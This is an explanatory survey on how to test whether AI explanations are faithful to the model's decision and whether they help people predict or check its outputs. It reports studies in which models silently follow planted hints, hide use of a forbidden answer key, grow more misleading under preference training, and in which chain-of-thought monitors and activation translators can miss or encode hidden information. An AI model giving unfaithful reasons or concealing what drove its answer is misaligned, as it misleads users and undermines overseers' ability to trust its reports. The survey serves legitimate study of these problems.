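# Readable explanations unrelated to the decision: how to test whether an explanation helps people predict or check a model

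## What explanations are for, and how a readable one can be unrelated to the decision

Many AI systems give reasons for their outputs. A classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories, may return "refuse" on a loan application along with a sentence about the applicant's income. A large language model, which learns to produce text from very large amounts of it, will justify almost any answer on request. People use these reasons to decide whether to accept an output, to look for faults in the system, and sometimes to contest a decision about themselves. These uses all depend on the reasons being informative about how the system works or whether its answer is right, but an explanation can be well written without being informative about either.

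In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what to test a system for. Nobody needs an explanation from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because its errors do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. But a lender that wants fair decisions can't write down everything fairness requires and then test for it, and a developer can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. An explanation is supposed to let a person inspect what those tests leave out.

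### Forms of explanation

Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes three forms of explanation. Highlights mark the input words that most influenced the output. A free-text explanation gives reasons in ordinary sentences and can include information that is not in the input. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a free-text explanation. A model reads that a man is leaning over a pickup truck and concludes that he is touching a truck. Its explanation is that leaning over a truck implies touching it.

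For a post-hoc explanation, the model first draws an answer y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then draws an explanation z from p(z | x, y), so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. With reasoning text, the model first draws the reasoning steps r from p(r | x) and then the answer from p(y | x, r), so the steps can influence the answer. They have no influence if p(y | x, r) is the same whatever r contains.

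### Faithful, plausible and useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. Faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. A third property, which Sun calls utility, is whether the explanation makes people measurably better at a stated task than they are without it. Asking people whether an explanation helped does not establish its utility. Schuff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which users trusted one decision aid more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other.

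An invented example shows that an explanation can have one of the three properties and lack another. A lender's written policy allows a loan if the monthly repayment is at most a third of the applicant's monthly income. The lender's model does not use income. It approves every applicant with a postcode in the north of the city and refuses everyone in the south. One northern applicant earns 3,600 a month and would repay 900. The model approves the loan with the explanation "Approved, because the repayment is only a quarter of the applicant's income." This explanation is plausible, because the figures are true and a loan officer would find it convincing, but it is not faithful, because the postcode alone determined the decision.

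Whether the text is useful depends on the task. An officer who must confirm that the approval complies with the policy can do so by dividing 900 by 3,600. An auditor who must predict whom the model will approve next learns the wrong rule from the same sentence. If a southern applicant has identical finances, the auditor will predict approval, but the model will reject the application.

The auditor's mistake may stay hidden for a long time. Suppose that income and postcode point to the same outcome for 90 of every 100 real applicants, because richer people tend to live in the north. An auditor who predicts by income will be right for those 90, even though the model doesn't use income. A test that changes the postcode and holds income fixed would reveal the mistake immediately, but a test on ordinary applications might not.

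Schuff and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that can be applied to the lender. If the lender replaced the postcode model with one that does apply the income rule, the approval text could stay the same, word for word. It would be as plausible as before, but it would now be faithful. Readers can't distinguish the two situations from the text alone, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgements of an explanation's quality as evidence of its faithfulness. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a judge mistakes it for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

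### Predicting the model and checking its answer

The officer and the auditor have different jobs. Developers, auditors and regulators mostly need to predict what the model will do on inputs they have not yet seen, so they need explanations that reflect the rule it actually uses. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make prediction the criterion for faithfulness. They hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In the loan case, whether an explanation meets this criterion depends heavily on which related inputs are chosen.

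A person making a single decision usually has the other job, checking whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps here only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Without further help, a person must either solve the maze or trust the report. If the system also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions may take an exponentially long search to find but are quick to check. One such problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Checking a finished colouring takes one pass over the connections.

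Checking the route through the maze doesn't depend on how the system found it, so the line would be just as useful if the system had guessed. Fok and Weld therefore rank faithfulness below verifiability for a single decision, though they grant that faithful explanations may help people understand a system better over time.

Few tasks are as easy to check as the maze, and even there, a drawn route that reaches the exit proves that a route exists, but one that hits a wall does not prove that none does. A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted compliments are not enough to show whether a film review is favourable, and in Fok and Weld's example the review goes on to call the film terrible. Some answers cannot be checked when the decision is made. The loan officer can confirm that an approval meets the lender's policy, but not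 that the borrower will repay.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, seem to disagree with Fok and Weld, because they hold that no one can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also advise people to treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of its reasoning. The two positions are compatible if the reader does evaluate the argument. A step needs to reflect the model's process only if the reader trusts it because "the model reasoned this way" instead of verifying it.

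In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic traced the internal computation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. This explanation doesn't match the model's computation, but a reader can still follow the procedure to confirm that 95 is right.

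An explanation unrelated to the decision can do harm. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, but the prediction is based on the number of days since the patient's last appointment. A physician reassured by the medical vocabulary may accept a bad prediction without checking it.

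| | Useful | Not useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Connected to the decision** | The postcode model with the text "Refused, because the applicant lives in the south": an auditor can predict its next decision | The numerical weights of a large linear model, an example from Fok and Weld: accurate, but too many to work through |
| **Not connected to the decision** | Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the one, reported by Anthropic: a reader can check the sum | The blood counts in the epilepsy example of Agarwal and colleagues: they help neither to predict the model nor to catch its error |

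An explanation that helps with one task can be of little use for another. The description of carrying the one is little help in predicting which sums Claude 3.5 Haiku will get wrong. An honest mention of the postcode exposes a bad rule, but it doesn't show whether refusing the southern applicant was correct, since that applicant may also fail the income test.

The fact that an explanation helps users is also poor evidence that it is connected to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, accept more of the correct outputs, and so perform better. Yet the highlights would not show which words drove any decision. Explanations will help users in this way whenever the better-looking ones tend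 to accompany correct outputs.

### How unrelated text arises

One cause is imitation, since language models learn to explain from explanations that people have written. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) concludes that the models' explanations apparently reproduce the patterns in that writing without reporting the process behind the output. In the addition case, Anthropic similarly suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku could learn how people describe addition from its training text but had to develop its own way of adding. The loan model's explanation would have a similar origin, because people who justify loans talk about income.

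An explanation can also be unrelated to the decision because the model generates it afterwards. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, stresses that a model's account of its own answer comes from another run of the model, not from a look back at the earlier run. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues more cautiously that nothing guarantees the second run uses whatever caused the first answer. It might use that cause, even without naming it. But experiments with planted hints have shown that stated reasons can differ from real causes. Reasoning written before the answer can have the same problem. When Anthropic gave its model a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, the model sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted answer.

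Training also encourages plausible explanations. Developers commonly train language models to produce responses that human raters prefer, often using a reward model, a second program that scores responses in the raters' place. Neither the raters nor the reward model has information about how the language model reached its answer. Agarwal and colleagues argue that rewarding responses that read well therefore amounts to training for plausibility.

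Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, demonstrated the incentive on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta. They gave it mathematics problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the book's solutions. Including the solution raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that disclosed using it differed by only 1.6 points. The reward model gave correct answers lower scores if they disclosed using the book. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and disclosures fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Few prompts outside this experiment contain a forbidden answer key, but reward models there also score responses without information about how the model reached its answer.

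Human raters are subject to the same pressure. In an earlier experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether models' outputs were correct (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). Training on human feedback made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

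An explanation can still be related to the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) covers models that explain their answers by editing the input in a way that should change the answer. The larger models' edits changed the answer more often. However, prompting the models with rationales brought the edits closer to human reasons but made them less faithful.

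### Over-reliance

The practical danger of a convincing but unrelated explanation is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting an output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) uses "over-reliance" more broadly, to include giving a language model work that it should not have.

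Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. A person who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly in deferring to an adviser who is right 99.999% of the time, even when the adviser turns out to be wrong. This is a fair criticism of the outcome-based definition as a standard for how people should act, but the definition is still useful for measurement because an experimenter who knows the right answers can count the cases.

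The count must separate the model's right outputs from its wrong ones. Suppose the loan model complies with the policy in 80 of 100 cases, and an officer working alone gets 70 right. An explanation so persuasive that the officer accepts every output will raise the officer's score to 80, even though the officer approves all 20 errors and no longer contributes anything.

### Three levels of testing

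Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations by how closely they resemble real use. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task: doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or pupils take a test after using a program that gives homework hints. A good comparison at this level is how much a human expert's explanation would have helped. These studies give the strongest evidence, but they are slow and expensive because they take up specialists' time.

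At the middle level, ordinary people do a simplified task. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked participants about recipes and medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. Participants read a set of rules and then predicted the system's recommendation, judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether that judgement would change if one fact about the alien changed. A recommendation can fit the rules and still be wrong, because a rule can be bad. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a simpler exercise at this level, in which people pick the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility.

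Two kinds of test directly measure whether an explanation is useful. In a prediction test, people guess what the model will output, with and without the explanation. Researchers call this simulatability. In a checking test, people judge whether the model's output is correct, again with and without the explanation. Comparing the two conditions is essential because people can often predict or check a good deal from the input alone.

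The cheapest level involves no people. A researcher computes a stand-in for the explanation's quality, such as the size of a decision tree or the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used. They also accept it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

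## Finding out whether the text is connected to the decision

An auditor could test the lender's model by changing only an applicant's postcode, and researchers test language models in a similar way. They add something to the input that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. They also edit the explanation to see whether the answer changes, and in a few cases they compare the explanation with a record of the model's internal computation.

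### Adding a hint to the input

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the usual test with the question of whether 3! (three factorial, or 1 × 2 × 3) equals 3 or 6. The model multiplies the numbers and picks 6. The researcher then asks again, adding that the suggested answer is 3. If the model now writes "3! = 3" and picks 3 without mentioning the suggestion, its reasoning text omits what changed its answer.

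Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Some of their hints were suggested answers, and others were patterns, such as a prompt whose worked examples all had (A) as the right option. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the hints systematically shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning text did not mention the hints.

*CRoS* (2026) adds hints towards wrong answers to questions that the model gets right unaided, so that the model's ordinary errors are less likely to be mistaken for effects of the hint. The questions are also open-ended, because a model choosing among four options will often pick the hinted one by chance. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning text acknowledges the hint's influence.

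Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and leaked grading code. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The reasoning texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

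Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a person who reads only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence.

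These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. Keyword matching gave a rate of 74.4%, and adding a panel of language models raised it to 82.6%. A single model gave 69.7% under a stricter standard, which counted an acknowledgement only if the hint mattered to the reasoning. Rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both scored acknowledgements the same way.

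Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They used graduate-level science questions that each model could answer unaided. They measured how often a model followed a hint toward a wrong option without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose the same option without a hint. When the prompt stated an answer outright, the difference ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5.

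Dhoot and colleagues then replaced the stated answer with a small calculation. If A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on, X + D is 23 + 3, or 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which points to option C. A model that has to write out this calculation to follow the hint will leave a trace of it in the reasoning text. For most models the difference fell close to zero, and for GPT-5.5 it fell to 0.05. Qwen3.5-122B still showed 0.17, though on a different kind of puzzle. The experiment does not show whether models were unable to follow the harder hints silently or were less inclined to follow them once they had spelled them out. Models also often wrote out calculations they could have done without writing. Dhoot and colleagues warn that models might stop doing this if training penalised revealing text.

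The same researchers tested OLMo 3, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. After training to imitate example responses, the model's reasoning text often contained a statement that its calculation contradicted the planted answer, but the model then gave that answer anyway. In cases where the model followed the hint, the text left it out 43% of the time, after a correction for chance. After training on preferred responses, this rose to 57%, and the text more often reworked the derivation to reach the planted answer. The test covered only one model family and 100 questions, but the change is what one would expect if training on preferences rewards convincing text.

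Where the hint appears also affects how often a model records using it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political ones, before asking a question whose answer those preferences might sway. One scenario was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails, and the information came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. Every model recorded its decision to tailor the answer more often when the preference was explicit, and more often when it came in the user's message. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the user's message and the tool result ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

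Parcalabescu and Frank point out that no one should expect a model's explanation to include a feature the model does not recognise. Gema and colleagues tested for this by giving eleven of their models only the preference material. Each identified the preference with more than 80% accuracy, so failure to recognise it can't explain most of the omissions.

An omission may also mean that the text is incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many reasoning texts for the same question and measured how often at least one acknowledged the hint as the number of texts grew. For a hint attributed to a professor, the rate for gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, approached 0.9 with 16 texts. For hints hidden in black squares or metadata, more texts made little difference. Distinguishing incomplete texts from false ones helps in diagnosing the model,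 but it is of little help to a reader, who normally sees only one text.

### Editing the text

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether reasoning text influences the answer by altering the reasoning text of Claude models and letting them answer again. They cut the text short, inserted a mistake, reworded its beginning or replaced it with dots. If the researcher changes the last step in the factorial example to "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and the model still answers 6, it has ignored that step. According to Young, the text's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

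According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), removing steps shows whether the model needs them, while inserting an error shows whether incorrect text constrains what the model writes next.

When a model ignores an edit to its reasoning text, the result is hard to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank note that reasoning text improved accuracy only marginally in the work of Lanham and colleagues, so the models could often have answered from the question alone. A model may also reject text because someone else inserted it. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that models often ignore inserted text even when it is the correct solution. In early runs, the model either stopped reasoning at once or began the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" and returned to its own line of thought. To make the model engage with the inserted text, the researchers had to block both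 such words and the marker that ends the reasoning for the next 200 tokens (short pieces of text). Without such a precaution, an editing test can understate the influence of reasoning text.

Text that influences the answer may still omit a cause. Suppose a model writes "3! = 3" because of the planted suggestion, then picks 3 because of that line. Deleting the line might well restore the right answer, in which case the text would pass the editing test even though it doesn't mention the suggestion.

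Post-hoc explanations need a different test because the answer is already fixed when the model writes them. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) turned the reasons in an explanation into a new input. If those reasons were sufficient for the original answer, the model should give the same answer again. It gave a different answer in up to 14% of cases on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and in up to 40% on a common-sense task. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute much of the difference between the two rates to the hand-written rules used to build the new inputs for each task.

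Researchers can also delete one sentence of the explanation at a time to find out which sentences affect the model's decision. They can then ask readers to guess which sentences those are and score the guesses against the results.

### Comparing the text with the model's computation

Tests on inputs and outputs could easily miss the mismatch in Anthropic's addition example. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation described carrying the one, but the model had added differently. Both methods give the right sum, so the explanation was consistent with the answer, and no hint had changed that answer. The researchers found the mismatch by tracing the computation.

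Tracing starts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers look for recurring patterns in these numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ends in 5". They then estimate how strongly each pattern contributes to other patterns and to the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph on a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result. The graph showed that an "ends in 91" pattern was active while the model processed the problem, before it called the tool, and that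 this pattern outweighed the "ends in 92" pattern from the tool's result. The answer was right, but a user would have been wrong to think it came from the tool.

### Translating activations into sentences

Attribution graphs take expertise to read, so several groups have built systems that translate activations into ordinary sentences. A translator language model receives activations from a target language model and describes them or answers questions about them. Like other free-text explanations, its output can be unrelated to what the target computed.

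Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that a translator could do well on existing benchmarks without any activations. In a typical item, the target reads about a country and the translator names its currency. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, a trained translator called LIT averaged 64% over six such tasks. The same model, given only the question and the text the target had read, also averaged 64%.

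Li and colleagues therefore needed facts that only the target knew. They invented people, each with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and so on, and trained the target on biographies of them. The translator had no such training and could know these facts only from the target's activations. The results for LIT depended on how guessable the facts were:

| Facts about the invented people | Country named correctly |
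|---|---|
| In line with what the person's name suggests | 72% |
| Shuffled among the people | 3% |
| Invented as well, so that no real-world knowledge helps | 0% |

When the facts were shuffled, the translators' answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The translators were largely relying on their own associations with the names.

Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, training the translator but not the target on the invented facts. A faithful translator would have scored zero, since the target had no information about these people. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so luck accounts for some of this. But even a lucky guess had to come from the translator, because the target had not been trained on the invented values. The experiments used models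 of about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder in May 2026. It learns to translate activations into text without needing correct descriptions to learn from. One model turns an activation h into a text z, and a second model uses only z to produce a reconstruction ĥ of the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The idea is that if the activation can be rebuilt from the text, the text must contain information about it. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if ĥ does no better than the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

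To find out whether the texts describe something the model uses, the researchers edited them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the text for the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to finish with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to endings such as "mouse" about half the time.

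That result might mean only that inserting the idea of a mouse makes the word more likely. A second edit is harder to explain this way. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text, and altering the activation to match, made odd numbers more common, even though the edit contained no odd number.

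The texts also contain false details. One described a passage on Korean historical records and named a chronicle the passage did not mention. The texts were more reliable about themes than specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring positions were more likely to be true.

A later paper, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), questions whether reconstruction is the right test, because a text can score well above chance by conveying only the gist. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth, the paired models also developed private codes, in which false wording carried information needed for reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own autoencoders, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

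*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. Suppose the first model always wrote "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the second always swapped them back. The score would stay the same, but the text would mislead a human reader.

In Denamganaï's experiments, a language model acting as judge had to pick out the true account of a conversation from similar but false ones, using text that an autoencoder had translated from another model's activations. On a scale where 0% is the judge's performance with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% with the autoencoder's text for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Denamganaï also tested whether the text revealed that a hint had caused the model's answer. A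 simple classifier trained on the activations could detect the hint's role, but the autoencoder's text never mentioned the hint, an omission that researchers also find in models' reasoning text.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) controls for facts that the target model would have stated anyway. One task is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The researchers ask the target, Qwen3-8B, for the same fact in 32 different phrasings. If Qwen3-8B can name the language when asked, an autoencoder's text that names it hasn't revealed anything hidden.

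### Objections to tests on inputs and outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the hint and editing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model could use one mechanism to answer and another to explain, and its explanation could be consistent with its answer without describing how it reached that answer, as in the addition example. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave different verdicts, which is hard to explain if they all measure the same property.

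Their alternative, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. A word's contribution is its average effect when added to many subsets of the other words. This gets closer to how the model processes the input, but Parcalabescu and Frank still class it as a measure of self-consistency.

They do accept that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, so the tests keep much of their value. Failing a test is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, even though passing one doesn't establish that it is faithful. If a hint reliably moves a model's answers to a wrong option and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has omitted a cause, whatever the internal mechanism is. An auditor may also care more about consistency than about mechanism. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's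 explanations of itself help other language models predict its behavior on related inputs.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that even small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answer. Removing a comma can do so, and the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. The content of a hint might therefore not be what made an answer switch. Unnatural edits can also cause refusals or other behaviour that has little to do with the original decision.

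Controls address much of this problem. Random disturbance should spread answers across the options, whereas a hint moves them towards one. Subtracting the rate at which the model picks the hinted option without a hint removes choices it would have made anyway. Gema and colleagues compared responses to each scenario with and without the preference information, and counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without it. Such precautions can change the result. When Dhoot and colleagues limited the test to questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer, the rate at which it followed the harder hints roughly halved, while the rate for simple hints barely changed.

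Even good controls support claims about rates, not about individual answers. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong option 5 times in 100 without a hint and 40 times in 100 with one. The hint accounts for about 35 of the 40 choices, but the counts don't show which 35.

Most of these studies used a language model or a keyword search to check whether the text mentioned the hint. Neither method can show whether a person would notice the mention and understand what it implies, or whether reading the text would help them predict the model or catch its mistakes.

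## Experiments in which people predict what the model will do

A prediction test compares people's accuracy in a round with explanations against a baseline round without them. The difference is the measure of usefulness:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If an auditor predicts 30 of 50 loan decisions correctly without explanations and 36 of 50 with them, accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, a gain of 12 percentage points.

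Doshi-Velez and Kim described two forms of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In a counterfactual prediction test, people see an input with the model's output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. For example, the changed version might give the northern loan applicant a southern postcode.

### Why the test needs controls

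People must predict the model's answer even when they think it is wrong, and they don't do this naturally. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people who have no explanation expect an AI system to decide as they would. In the paper's experiment, participants predicted which of two labels an image classifier had given to each of 89 photographs, 59 of which it had labelled wrongly. One group saw only the photographs, and another also saw a map of the regions that had most influenced the classifier.

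To model the second group's predictions, Yang and colleagues started with the first group's and adjusted them according to how closely each map resembled the regions people would have marked themselves. The modelled and actual predictions correlated at 0.86. People apparently interpret an explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. A loan officer who would justify an approval by income may therefore read the lender's text as confirming what they already assumed.

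People asked to predict a model's answers may rely on their own judgement of what is correct, which can distort the test. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a person who knows nothing about the model but gives the right answer every time will predict 80 of its outputs. An explanation that teaches people more about the subject could therefore raise their scores without revealing anything about the model. Clear instructions help but may not fully prevent this.

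In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well people could predict classifiers that chose between two outputs. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases for each output, so that someone who always gave the true answer would predict the classifier correctly only half the time.

A second problem is leakage, which occurs when an explanation gives away the output. The text "Refused, because the applicant lives in the south" lets anyone predict the refusal without understanding the model. Some later studies adjust for leakage statistically, but Hase and Bansal prevented it by never explaining the items that people had to predict. Their forward test had four steps:

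1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and a changed version of the input. They predicted the output for the changed version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. If the model usually gave the same output for both versions, participants could often predict correctly just by repeating the original output. Hase and Bansal therefore chose the changes so that the output stayed the same half the time.

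Participants also had to make a prediction for every item. If they could have skipped the hard ones, an explanation that applied to very few inputs would have looked better than it was.

### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses about two classifiers from 32 undergraduates, some of whom took the test twice. One classifier judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The study tested five kinds of explanation, none of them free text. LIME listed the words or facts with the most weight in a simple approximation of the model. Anchor gave a rule under which the output would very probably stay the same. Prototype showed a similar example, and Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that changed the output. Composite combined the other four.

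The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each response counts twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
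| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level. With twenty comparisons, about one would reach that level by chance even if no method worked, so the evidence for these two is modest. The evidence against the others is also weak, because most margins of error were around 10 points either way and the study could easily have missed a gain of 5 points.

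Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether participants would get the next answer right. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the best rated in both kinds of data, but did not clearly improve accuracy in either.

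One item suggests why some explanations failed. The film classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the sentence contained "bittersweet". The changed version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output switched to negative. Anchor's rule applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it gave no guidance about the changed version. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were right.

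LIME did better on a sentence that called a film bad but said it had "a funny moment or two". The classifier also rated this sentence as positive, and LIME showed that "funny" and "moment" outweighed the negative word. The changed version kept both words, and the classifier still rated it as positive. Among participants with LIME or Prototype explanations, correct predictions rose from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6. An explanation is most useful in this kind of test when it identifies what would have to change for the output to change.

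### Generality and precision

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extended the counterfactual test to free-text explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The main task was StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts to answer. For each explanation, language models wrote ten related follow-up questions. Human annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one.

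The annotators had to accept the model's claims, even false ones, and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. If a model had written that omnivores can use chopsticks, they had to predict that it would say pigs can too. If the explanation implied no answer to a follow-up question, they set the question aside.

Chen and colleagues calculated two measures from the follow-ups that remained:

precision = follow-ups where the model's answer matched the inference ÷ follow-ups where people could infer an answer

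generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those follow-ups

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. The follow-ups ask whether sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question doesn't count. A reader infers "yes" for the other three. If the model says yes for sparrows and no for penguins and ostriches, the reader is right about one of the three, so precision is 1/3. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of content words they share by the number of different content words in the pair. "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one of three, so their similarity is 1/3. The other pairs have the same similarity, so generality, which is one minus the average similarity, is 2/3.

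An explanation can be true and still have low precision. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

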